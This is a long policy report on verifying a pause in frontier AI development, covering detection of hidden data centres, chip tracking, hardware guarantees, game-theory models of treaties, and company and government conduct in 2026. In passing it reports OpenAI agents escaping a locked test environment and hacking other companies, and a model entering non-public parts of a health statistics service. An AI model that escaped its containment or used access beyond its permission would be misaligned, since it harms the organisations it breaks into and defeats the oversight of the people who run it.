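Satellites can find large data centres mainly because of their cooling equipment, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes as hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the practical lower limit for detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. One automated classifier recognised every data centre above that size in its satellite images and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100s uses the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container.

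These limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is hiding one, *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s can't be ruled out, though 100,000 would probably be difficult to conceal. The evidence is thin because the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Electricity records might not reveal a disguised site. Although a cluster of 100,000 H100s could draw up to 200 megawatts, a lot for one building, that is very little for a large country. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* equates 30 gigawatts with 2.5% of China's generating capacity, so 200 megawatts would be less than 0.02%.

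Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined whether a state could hide 100,000 H100s on the seabed. Undersea cables could easily deliver the power, and the water would help with cooling. Repairs would be much harder. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would have a fault every half hour, and nobody can reach into a sealed capsule to reconnect a cable. Construction would also occupy shipyards and cable-laying ships that outsiders can track. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state trying to cheat would be more likely to build underground or inside an ordinary-looking industrial site.

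A government may not need a single large site to train a model. *Mechanisms* considers a training run split across 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each. Even if splitting the run raised its cost by 30%, a state that badly wanted the model could afford it. Each site would be too small for satellites to find reliably, which is why *Mechanisms* favours tracking chips.

Secret projects also need people, any of whom might reveal the work. Published papers credit 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If 287 people each had an independent 1% chance of revealing a forbidden project, there would be a 94% chance that at least one of them did. With 50 people the chance would fall to about 40%, and a government would reduce it further by picking people it trusted and watching them closely. As AI takes over more of the engineering, a secret project will need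 fewer people.

### What could inspectors use now?

The methods that are ready soonest need the most access and cooperation. These estimates come from *Mechanisms* and from Baker and colleagues:

| Method | How soon | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and inspections | Within a year | Governments must open their data centres |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | With little preparation | Staff may be loyal or afraid |
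| Security processors added to existing chips | 1 to 3 years | Both sides must trust the design |
| Chips that report their location | 2 to 4 years | A state might extract their keys |
| New AI chips with stronger security | 2 to 5 years | Factories must replace much of the existing stock |

The estimates are from 2024 and 2025, but most of the delays are measured from the start of serious work, so they do not shrink just because time passes.

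Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify rules on large-scale AI: features inside chips, devices that intercept data between chips, external sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think states could eventually use all six together, but they expect that, for now, a determined state could get around the first three, which are technical. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, is somewhat more optimistic. It finds that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements, and that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

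American and Chinese experts may not find the same methods acceptable, so it matters who designs them. In November 2026, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which has authors from both countries. They divide verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, which they consider complementary. Inspections seem to belong to the first, cryptographic evidence about a workload to the second, and monitoring equipment in chips or data centres to the third. Shih and colleagues say that some methods are more mature than others, and recommend further testing and research that both countries can trust.

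In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues for proof. Modern cryptography can prove to an outsider what a computer did without revealing anything about a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) or its data. That would remove one of the main objections to inspection. But such a proof doesn't show that the owner has no other computers, so proof-based methods would still need chip tracking or a search for hidden sites.

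### Limits built into the chips

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would put a small security processor beside each AI chip and seal both in a case designed to disable the chip if anyone tampered with it. The processor could report what the chip had done or block forbidden work. Both sides of an agreement would have to trust the factory as well as the design. If somebody had sabotaged 1,000 devices and inspectors took apart one in every 1,000 devices at random, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of the sabotaged ones.

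*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* compares agreements that use flexHEGs only for verification with agreements that build the rules into the chips. Under verification alone, either side could defect suddenly, because each still has a large stock of chips that it could use for forbidden training. Built-in rules prevent this, since no party can change them without the others' approval. A state with its own chip industry could still leave the agreement by making unrestricted chips, but this would give its rivals time to react.

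According to the same report, however, agreements based on verification would probably be more stable in most circumstances. When one side breaks such an agreement, the other can respond at once with its own unrestricted chips. If the rules are built into the chips, a state that secretly finds a way around them can race while its rival's chips remain restricted, and the rival might need a long time to unlock them. Built-in rules would be the better choice if even a brief breach could be decisive, because the freedom to respond would then be of little use. According to the report, a breach lasting only hours probably couldn't have that effect, at least for now.

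A simple model supports the argument. Let continued cooperation be worth 1 to each side and winning a race be worth V. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. If p is the probability that a race ends in catastrophe, and w is the chance that the first side to cheat would win a race that didn't, cooperation is stable when

V(1 − p)w < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperation (V = 1.5) and p is 10%, w has to be below 74% to deter cheating. Quick detection keeps w close to 50%, so an agreement with good monitoring should survive. But if V is 2, w has to be below 56%, and even a modest head start would make cheating worthwhile.

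The report also states that once p exceeds 1/V, cooperation is stable however good the cheat's chances are, but its own formula gives a threshold of 1 − 1/V. The two thresholds are equal when V is 2, but if winning were worth four times as much as cooperation, p would have to exceed 75% rather than 25%. Governments that expect winning to bring lasting dominance are therefore much harder to restrain than the report suggests.

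### Would this be enough?

A government might be willing to hold back if it were 67% sure that its rival would too, but put the chance at only 50%. The rival's declarations alone would hardly help, because a rival that was racing would make them too. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) likewise holds that self-reporting does not replace external verification.

Spot checks at declared sites help more, but perhaps not enough. Suppose that 70% of racing governments would use hidden sites and the other 30% would cheat at declared ones. Inspectors who caught 90% of the cheating at declared sites, but never found a hidden one, would catch 27% of racers. A clean report would raise the government's confidence only from 50% to 58%. If sales records, whistleblowers and intelligence also exposed half of the hidden sites, inspectors would catch 62% of racers, and a clean report would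 raise confidence to 72%. That would be enough for the government to hold back, but not for a more fearful one that needed 91%.

The same inspections may also reassure the United States more than China. If inspectors missed 5% of the 1.1 million chips that Epoch AI attributed to China, about 56,000 chips would go uncounted. Missing 5% at Colossus 2, a single American data centre, would leave about as much computing power uncounted, and the United States has more large AI data centres than any other country. Inspectors in the United States might therefore have to count more accurately to give China equal confidence.

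The risk from an unwilling government depends on how much it could do before its rival found out. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 operations in a month, and one of 10,000 could do so in under ten months. A single run would not necessarily make cheating worthwhile, since the victim in Gan's example has about 6 to 12 months to respond. But *How to Catch a GPU* notes that researchers have barely investigated active concealment. It is therefore hard to say whether the chance of finding a disguised cluster in that time would reach the 32% needed for deterrence.

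Good tracking of chips at the factories would at least stop a hidden cluster from growing, so the search for undeclared chips would matter most when the agreement began. It would also help that a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s would be less than a tenth the size of Colossus 2. Under a strict cap, though, Colossus 2 could not legally train a frontier model, and the hidden cluster might be the only one in the world doing so.

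### Better algorithms and a fixed cap

The number of operations in a training run is an increasingly poor guide to what the resulting model can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of them advanced the frontier of AI. The two proposed caps of 10^27 operations, ten times higher, would have allowed all of those models.

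Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. An outside estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year, twice the older figure in *Mechanisms*. At that rate, a cap of 10^25 operations would have to fall to about 3 × 10^23 after two years to exclude equally capable models. The number of chips needed to cheat would fall just as fast. A training run that needs 100,000 H100s today would need fewer than 3,000 in two years, and satellites would probably miss a cluster that size. Even at threefold a year, the run would need only about 11,000.

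Governments could keep lowering the cap, but would then have to monitor many more, smaller clusters, including some in universities and ordinary businesses. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that the search for hidden sites would fail first as the cap falls. Tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones would hold up better, because inspectors can check each chip individually. A cap on training runs also doesn't cover improvements that developers make to a finished model with much less computing power, so the draft treaty sets a separate limit of 10^23 operations for these.

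A cap might also slow improvement in algorithms, because developers test new methods on large clusters. Kaplan still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The sixfold rate comes from years when nobody limited those experiments, so it may overstate how fast a cap would lose its effect. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments could also restrict chip production and expensive experiments with algorithms, though at a high cost. They doubt that any fixed cap could work indefinitely. A cap's purpose would be to delay dangerous capabilities until people understood them and had prepared defences.

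### Export controls

Export controls limit a rival's computing power without its consent. By 2025 the United States controlled sales of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries, according to Baker and colleagues. The policy shifted in December 2025, when Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips, though not its newest ones, to approved customers in China.

Controls limit what a rival could achieve by racing, whether or not anyone catches it, so they can hold back an unwilling one. But they do nothing to reassure a willing rival, which could still race with whatever chips it had. China could also get some banned chips. *International Security Applications* cites press reports from 2024 that smugglers and front companies were supplying Nvidia chips to China.

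Export controls could make a later compute cap either easier or harder to verify. *Mechanisms* argues that concentrating chips in a few countries would help, since fewer governments would have to join the agreement, but that wider controls might speed up China's own chip production and give inspectors another supply chain to watch. Smuggling adds to the number of chips without honest sales records, which would be the hardest for inspectors to find.

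The United States could also bargain with the controls. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how buyers used exported chips, it could replace bans on whole countries with narrower rules, and American companies would sell more. China would get access to chips in return for accepting monitoring, which might make inspections attractive even to a government that doubted the value of a cap.

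## What would make a pause hold between states and between companies?

A pause between states can hold only if each party can check that the others are keeping to it, and can respond in time if they aren't. Companies in the same country have an easier problem, because a law can punish any company that races, and each company can then be assured that its rivals face the same punishment. In 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies said they wanted to slow down together, but some critics thought they wanted protection from competition.

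### Two designs for a pause between states

The AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, released *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. The group calls this year-by-year scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations.

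The two designs involve different kinds of pause. MIRI's agreement would immediately stop progress towards superintelligence by limiting the scale of training and restricting some research. Plan A would let development continue under joint regulation. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), AI grows quickly in the early 2030s, and the two countries pause in the mid-2030s, when models match human geniuses. Researchers then work on aligning AI with its makers' intentions before companies deploy millions of these models.

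| Clause | Plan A | MIRI's draft | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the parties declare | AI chips, with 98.5% of them tracked, and AI research | Clusters larger than 16 H100s | Reassures |
| What inspectors check | Audited data centres, called "whitesites" | Where chips are, how owners use them, and whether anyone is doing banned research | Reassures, and deters if a response follows |
| What follows a violation | Other parties are close enough to the frontier that no state can defect safely | Sanctions, then sabotage or force as a last resort | Deters |
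| How the pause ends | In stages, with superintelligence in 2040 | When superintelligence can be developed safely | Reassures, if the parties believe it |

Plan A's declarations go further than MIRI's because they cover research as well as chips. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that lets both countries take their time without worrying that the other is cutting corners. That worry is an assurance problem, and open research would help because each government could read what the other's laboratories were learning. MIRI's draft instead bans some research, and a research ban is harder to verify than a chip count.

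Tracking 98.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted would leave about 300,000 untracked. If those were all H100s in one place, they could exceed MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations in a little over two hours. A cheat would first have to gather them from many owners without anyone noticing. The figure therefore shows how much a pause depends on the search for hidden sites, not how easy cheating would be.

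The designs differ most in how they deter violations. MIRI's draft lets members use sanctions against a country trying to build superintelligence, and then cyberattacks or military force if nothing else works. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) states that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. As in the more dangerous version of Gan's model, a government that believed this could not credibly threaten to restart its own programme, so the draft relies on other threats.

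*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would also make violations easier to establish. It would count any AI development that breaks the treaty's limits without permission as an attempt to create superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what a cluster's owner intended. But an honest mistake about the limits could set off the same response as a secret project.

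Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, compares the agreement to a defensive military coalition, which former enemies have sometimes formed against an urgent common threat. The comparison fits an assurance problem better than an enforcement problem. Allies gain nothing if their common enemy wins, but a government that expects to control its own superintelligence sees the rival state as the threat and the technology as a weapon against that state.

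Plan A would deter defection partly by reducing what a defector could gain. Buteau explains in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that the plan lets many companies and countries catch up to near the frontier, and tries to prevent any state from safely turning a large cluster into a sudden superintelligence project. Plan A would also make restraint more attractive. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, economic growth in the scenario roughly doubles every year even with the slowdown, although only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. MIRI concedes that its draft would give up some beneficial uses of AI, so Plan A offers a higher R, the payoff from joint restraint.

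Plan A sets a schedule for loosening the pause's limits, so a government can see that it is not agreeing to stay in second place forever. But both sides also know roughly when that will happen, and each has reason to prepare for it. MIRI's draft has no end date, so somebody would have to judge when superintelligence had become safe to build, and a government that was behind might suspect the leader of delaying that judgement.

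Both designs would have to last much longer than the roughly 19 months that Gan estimates for a monitored pause, although controlling the number of chips would make the response window shrink more slowly. Plan A assumes its own limit of about ten years, after which untrackable computing power becomes feasible. It also relies on "trustless" verification technology, which works without either side trusting the other and would take one or two years to develop.

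*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes that the United States and China give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies, without waiting for futuristic technology. This access could reassure each government about the companies it already knows of, but detecting a secret state project would require other methods.

### Would a rival use the pause to catch up?

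A common objection to a pause is that an unwilling rival would use it to catch up. Even without cheating, the rival could study published methods, train researchers and have caught up with the leader by the time the limits were lifted. In November 2026 Dario Amodei called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

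The objection is serious for a leader that expects the race to resume. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both sides move at the same pace. Suppose that winning is worth 10 and coming second 2, as in the RAND example. If the follower draws level during the pause, the leader's chance of winning falls to 50%, which lowers the expected value of its position by 0.38 × 8, or about 3. It should agree to the pause only if the extra safety is worth more than that. If the countries shared the benefits of AI so that coming second was worth 7, losing the lead would lower the expected value by only about 1.1.

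MIRI's draft accepts most of the objection. It lists the loss of America's technological lead and the risk of verification leaking sensitive information as drawbacks, but argues that racing is more dangerous. That argument is sufficient for a government that agrees about the danger, but no change to the draft will persuade one that expects to win safely.

Plan A is meant partly to let parties that are behind catch up. Buteau reports that its designers find a temporary monopoly over superintelligence by a few executives, officials or states just as unacceptable as losing control of it. If many parties are near the frontier, none can easily gain such a monopoly, and they don't have to fear that the leader will use the pause to secure one. That should reassure China more than a plan that froze the current ranking.

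However, closely matched rivals are harder to restrain in Gan's model, because the victim of a breach has less time to respond. Spreading the technology would also let more parties attempt a breakout. Plan A therefore reduces the temptation to cheat but makes quick detection more important, and whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how well the plan's chip tracking works. Semafor reports that accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, reject the plan because they do not believe that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity.

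### "We stop if they stop"

Both designs rely on conditional commitments, in which each government promises to hold back for as long as the others do. Suppose governments A and B can each sign a pledge to hold back if the other has signed and is holding back. If only A signs, its condition is not met, and both governments race. Signing can therefore bring A the payoff from joint restraint or from a joint race, while refusing to sign always brings the payoff from a joint race.

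It follows that even an unwilling government has a reason to sign. In the prisoner's dilemma from the start of this report, it gets 3 if both sign and keep their word, and 2 if either refuses. Its preferences become a problem only after the pledge takes effect:

| What A does once both have signed | A's payoff in the stag hunt | A's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the pledge | 4 | 3 |
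| Breaks it without B finding out in time | 3 | 4 |
| Breaks it and B responds in time | 2 | 2 |

In the stag hunt, A would lose by breaking the pledge even if B never noticed. In the prisoner's dilemma, A gains most from breaking the pledge once B has stopped, which is also when the pledge takes effect. A therefore keeps its word only if B would have at least a 50% chance of discovering a breach in time. "We stop if they stop" solves an assurance problem once each side can tell whether the other has stopped, but in an enforcement problem its effectiveness depends on how well each side can detect breaches and respond to them.

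Parties that are willing to pause will still fail to do so if each waits for the other to stop first. A common starting date would solve this, as would a rule like the Montreal Protocol's, under which the pledge takes effect once enough parties have joined. An AI agreement could bind its signatories once developers with, say, 90% of frontier compute had joined. Parties could then sign early without the risk of being left behind, although others could still cheat secretly.

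The condition also has to be plausibly achievable. Suppose a company promises to stop if six named rivals do, and each rival independently has a 70% chance of agreeing. The chance that all six agree is only about 12%. A company with no wish to stop could make this promise and expect never to have to keep it. A vague condition such as "if the rest of the industry stops" commits the company to even less, because it can always find a developer that hasn't stopped.

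Amodei's November essay makes a different kind of conditional promise. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The promise depends on what Anthropic believes, which rivals can't inspect, and it would apply even if those rivals carried on developing AI. It may well be sincere, but it gives other companies little reason to slow down.

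### What changes when a government stands above the players

A law can fine every company that races, even if they all do, so it can restrain companies more reliably than the threat to restart a race restrains states. The RAND payoffs show what such a fine does. Let f be the expected fine, which is the amount multiplied by the chance that a racing company has to pay it. The fine lowers the payoff from racing by f whether or not the other company races too. With g as the gain from haste and c as the shared cost, the assurance threshold for two companies falls from g/c to

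(g − f)/c.

With g at 2, the threshold changes as follows for a company that is willing to hold back (c = 3) and one that is not (c = 1):

| Expected fine | Confidence a willing company needs | Confidence an unwilling company needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | Races regardless |
| 0.5 | 50% | Races regardless |
| 1 | 33% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 17% | 50% |
| 2 | None | None |

A small fine helps even when it would not stop an unwilling company, because a company that is willing to pause then needs less trust that its rivals will too. Once the expected fine is as large as the gain from moving ahead, both kinds of company will pause regardless of what they expect their rivals to do, so the government doesn't need to know which kind it is dealing with. The company must still be able to pay a fine that large.

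The law also doesn't bind developers in other countries. An American company might accept that its domestic rivals were bound and still fear a Chinese developer that wasn't. That company would still be in a race, although the law would make negotiation with China simpler by making the American companies act more like a single player.

### Pledges with and without penalties

A law that punishes all fast development can do harm if the danger turns out to be small. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022) used an evolutionary model to look for a way to avoid this. Developers in the model race for a prize and tend to copy the strategies that have earned others the most. Each developer can follow safety precautions or skip them. Skipping them lets it work faster but risks an accident that ruins its winnings.

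A simplified version, without the running costs and the smaller earnings along the way, shows why the level of risk matters. Suppose careless developers work s times as fast, so that they can win prizes s times as often, and lose each prize with probability p. If the prize is worth 1 at the careful pace, and developers at the same pace have even chances, then R is 1/2, T is s(1 − p), P is half of T, and S is 0. With s at 1.5:

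| Chance that haste ruins the prize | What the developers face |
|---|---|
| Below 33% | Both prefer a joint race to joint restraint |
| 33% to 67% | A prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 67% | A stag hunt |

Punishing every careless developer helps when the risk is in the middle range. When the risk is below 33%, punishment slows down work that both developers would rather do quickly, and a regulator may not know the risk in advance. Han and colleagues therefore let developers choose whether to make a binding pledge to act safely, and punish only those who break it. They find that this leads to socially beneficial outcomes in every short race they consider, whether other developers or an institution impose the penalties.

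The penalty makes the pledge useful in the middle range, where a developer would otherwise promise safety and then hurry. But in this model an accident ruins only the careless developer's own prize. If it also killed or impoverished other people, speed would be good for society over a much smaller range than for developers. Developers who decline to join a voluntary scheme also remain free to race, which is tolerable if they are competing for one product market but much less so if a single outsider could build a superintelligence.

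OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is closer to a pledge without penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that the one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators. It mentions future laws or regulations only vaguely. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Amodei called it "a start", and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, treated it as a success for Trump's leadership.

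### What the companies did in 2026

In February, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, a decision critics still cited in November, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). A promise to stop whatever others do exposes a company to S, the worst payoff in both games, so Anthropic's withdrawal is what theory predicts of a company that expects its rivals to race.

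On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company's underlying worry, set out in *When AI builds itself*, is that humans may be more likely to lose control of AI systems that can fully build their own successors. Some people were suspicious of the timing. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* notes that the call came days after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public.

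In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that he had felt the accident "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. The episode shows that a company can stop alone and that its estimate of the danger can change quickly, but pausing to deal with a security breach is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead.

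"Pacing the Frontier", a statement signed by more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies, including senior executives, came out a week later. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that it asked the American government to help build tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. OpenAI's statement, reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the need to pace development "at some point in the future".

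The signatories said no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios called this "the classic prisoner's dilemma", in which everyone may be safer if all slow down, but any company that slows alone risks losing. That description fits the stag hunt equally well, because it leaves out what a company would do if it knew its rivals had stopped.

Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all responded favourably the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Under Amodei's three-step plan, companies would admit outside evaluators, democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators without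 waiting for its rivals.

In November, Amodei outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. The government might be able to block training or releases. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals met with "a chilly reception" outside Anthropic. But AIAIAI.FYI reports that other companies' leaders were also calling for rules. OpenAI's leaders, for instance, said that developers should prove their safety measures before building smarter systems.

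### Fear, temptation or advantage?

This record could belong to companies that would gladly hold back if their rivals did, to companies that would race anyway, or to companies that want rules to weaken their competitors.

| Conduct | Willing but unsure of rivals | Would race anyway | Seeking advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraws a promise to pause alone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps developing at full speed | Yes, until reassured | Yes | Yes |
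| Asks for a law that binds everyone | Yes | Yes, if a joint race is worse for it | Yes, if rivals bear more of the cost |
| Asks for permission to agree on a slowdown | Yes | Perhaps, intending to cheat | Yes, to limit competition |

A company in a prisoner's dilemma may want a law against racing even though it would race without one, because every player prefers joint restraint to a joint race and an enforced law is the way to get it. So a chief executive can sincerely ask Congress to limit the pace of AI development and still intend to break any limit that Congress doesn't enforce.

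Sacks thinks the companies are seeking advantage. He called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. In September he had told Anthropic and OpenAI that since they were the frontier, they could simply "agree not to build" superintelligence (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He wanted them to stop asking for an approval process or an antitrust exemption, and thought product liability and market pressure already disciplined them.

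Sacks would have a point if only two companies mattered and both were willing to pause, because they would not need penalties to keep an agreement. But the two would still need to verify it, and to trust that Google, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers would not take the lead while they waited, so their failure to stop is weak evidence that they don't want to. Liability is also least effective against the greatest dangers, since a company can't pay more than it owns and no court could hear a case after human extinction. It is better suited to ordinary accidents, for which Europe begins to apply strict liability to software on 9 December 2026.

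The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, gathered signatures in November for a statement making a different charge. The signers called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, The Next Web reported. They ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, so they probably did not share one theory of Anthropic's motives. A company might race while warning because it wants to race, or because, like a frightened player in a stag hunt, it fears that others won't cooperate. The charge is stronger as a complaint about effects, because a company that races reluctantly still gives its rivals a reason to race. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

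Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic, Amodei's company, was winning the race whose pace he proposed to set. A general slowdown can suit the leader. If one company is three months ahead and each has to wait 90 days before using a new model to build the next, the leader waits first and the follower waits when it reaches the same point, so the gap stays at three months. The leader loses ground only to developers that the rule doesn't bind, or to followers that learn from its models during the wait. So the proposal is not obviously a sacrifice for Anthropic or an attack on its rivals. Audits with high fixed costs would be more suspicious, because they burden small companies most.

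Amodei's "Race to the Top" theory of how Anthropic improves the industry assumes that competition can also reward safety. He tells recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and writes that those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. Competition for recruits could spread a testing method or a safeguard quite effectively, but a company that expects to win a market worth trillions of dollars is unlikely to slow down to attract better applicants.

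Amodei's own words suggest that the diagnosis depends on whether companies are being asked to halt or to slow down. He opposes a pause because of authoritarian rivals, because of AI's benefits, and because he thinks people can build it safely. The last two reasons would apply even if every rival stopped. He therefore seems closer to preferring a joint race to a joint halt, though he describes slowing down as an assurance problem. The Center for AI Safety's signers who want a halt and the executives who want a slower pace may be talking about different games.

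A clearer test would be for each company to publish the conditions under which it would slow down, including which rivals would have to do the same, what evidence it would accept, and the date on which it would then act. A company willing to slow down should lose little by doing this. One that preferred to race would risk having to keep its promise or being seen to break it.

### Does antitrust law stand in the way?

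American companies that negotiate such a pledge with each other risk violating the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Amodei asked in September for the government to mediate talks between AI companies, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin the work.

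Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California. They argue that when rivals agree that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce", they harm consumers, who get less for their subscriptions. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. This complicates conditional commitments, because a company announces "we will slow down if you do" to reassure its rivals, and a rival that publicly accepts helps create evidence of an agreement.

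Whether such an agreement would be illegal depends on what it restrains and why. Courts judge many kinds of cooperation under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a special exemption for AI, and many wanted the authorities to publish guidance instead. A company can also ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which states whether the department would currently challenge a plan. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller also finds more room for joint safety work than the argument about a waiver suggests.

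A pact between companies to slow down carries more antitrust risk than joint work on testing. One of the Chamber's experts cited the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected safety as a justification for suppressing competition. A judge could also reject a private agreement to limit the pace of AI, even if the danger were real.

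The Trump administration is unlikely to give the companies the antitrust protection they want. When they approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, the administration called it "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and Sacks said they wanted to "form a cartel". Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and exemptions together (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), who criticize corporate monopolies and are not allies of the administration, also call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

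Asking for both an antitrust exemption and a law is consistent, since willing companies could use the exemption to reassure each other while Congress worked on the law. But a cartel would make the same request. A waiver limited to exchanging safety information and verifying compliance, with officials present, would provide most of the assurance companies need and give them less opportunity to collude.

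Antitrust law therefore mainly obstructs companies that are willing to hold back but need to discuss it with each other. It makes less difference to companies that would break a private pact anyway. Even with an exemption, only the companies themselves could punish a breach, whereas a statute would bind them whether or not they had a pact.

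## What do shared evaluations and safety institutes achieve?

Shared evaluations mostly help actors that are already willing to hold back. They can give rivals a common view of how dangerous their models are, and some evidence that each is keeping its commitments. But they can also show rivals how close the race is, which may make them less careful. Most safety institutes and outside evaluators need the consent of the companies they test and have no power of their own to stop a release.

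### What each kind of sharing tells a rival

Developers and governments can share test methods, test results, access to models and reports of incidents. A test method might be a set of tasks that measures how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon. A rival that receives it can use it to test its own models, but learns very little about the sharer's.

Results tell a rival more, because a model that can, say, break into well-defended computer networks is clearly capable as well as dangerous.

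Access to the model itself is the most convincing kind of sharing, because outsiders can run their own tests. It is also the riskiest for a developer, because a rival can train a model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that in September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation. China called the accusation "groundless". American companies are unlikely to give Chinese testers generous access while they believe the accusation.

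Incident reports describe what has already gone wrong. For example, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A company has little reason to invent such an embarrassing incident, so its rivals may take the report more seriously than a general warning.

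| What a developer shares | What a rival learns about the danger | About whether the developer keeps its commitments | About its lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Something, once it runs the tests itself | Nothing | Very little |
| Test results | A lot, if it believes them | Something, but only for the tested models | A lot |
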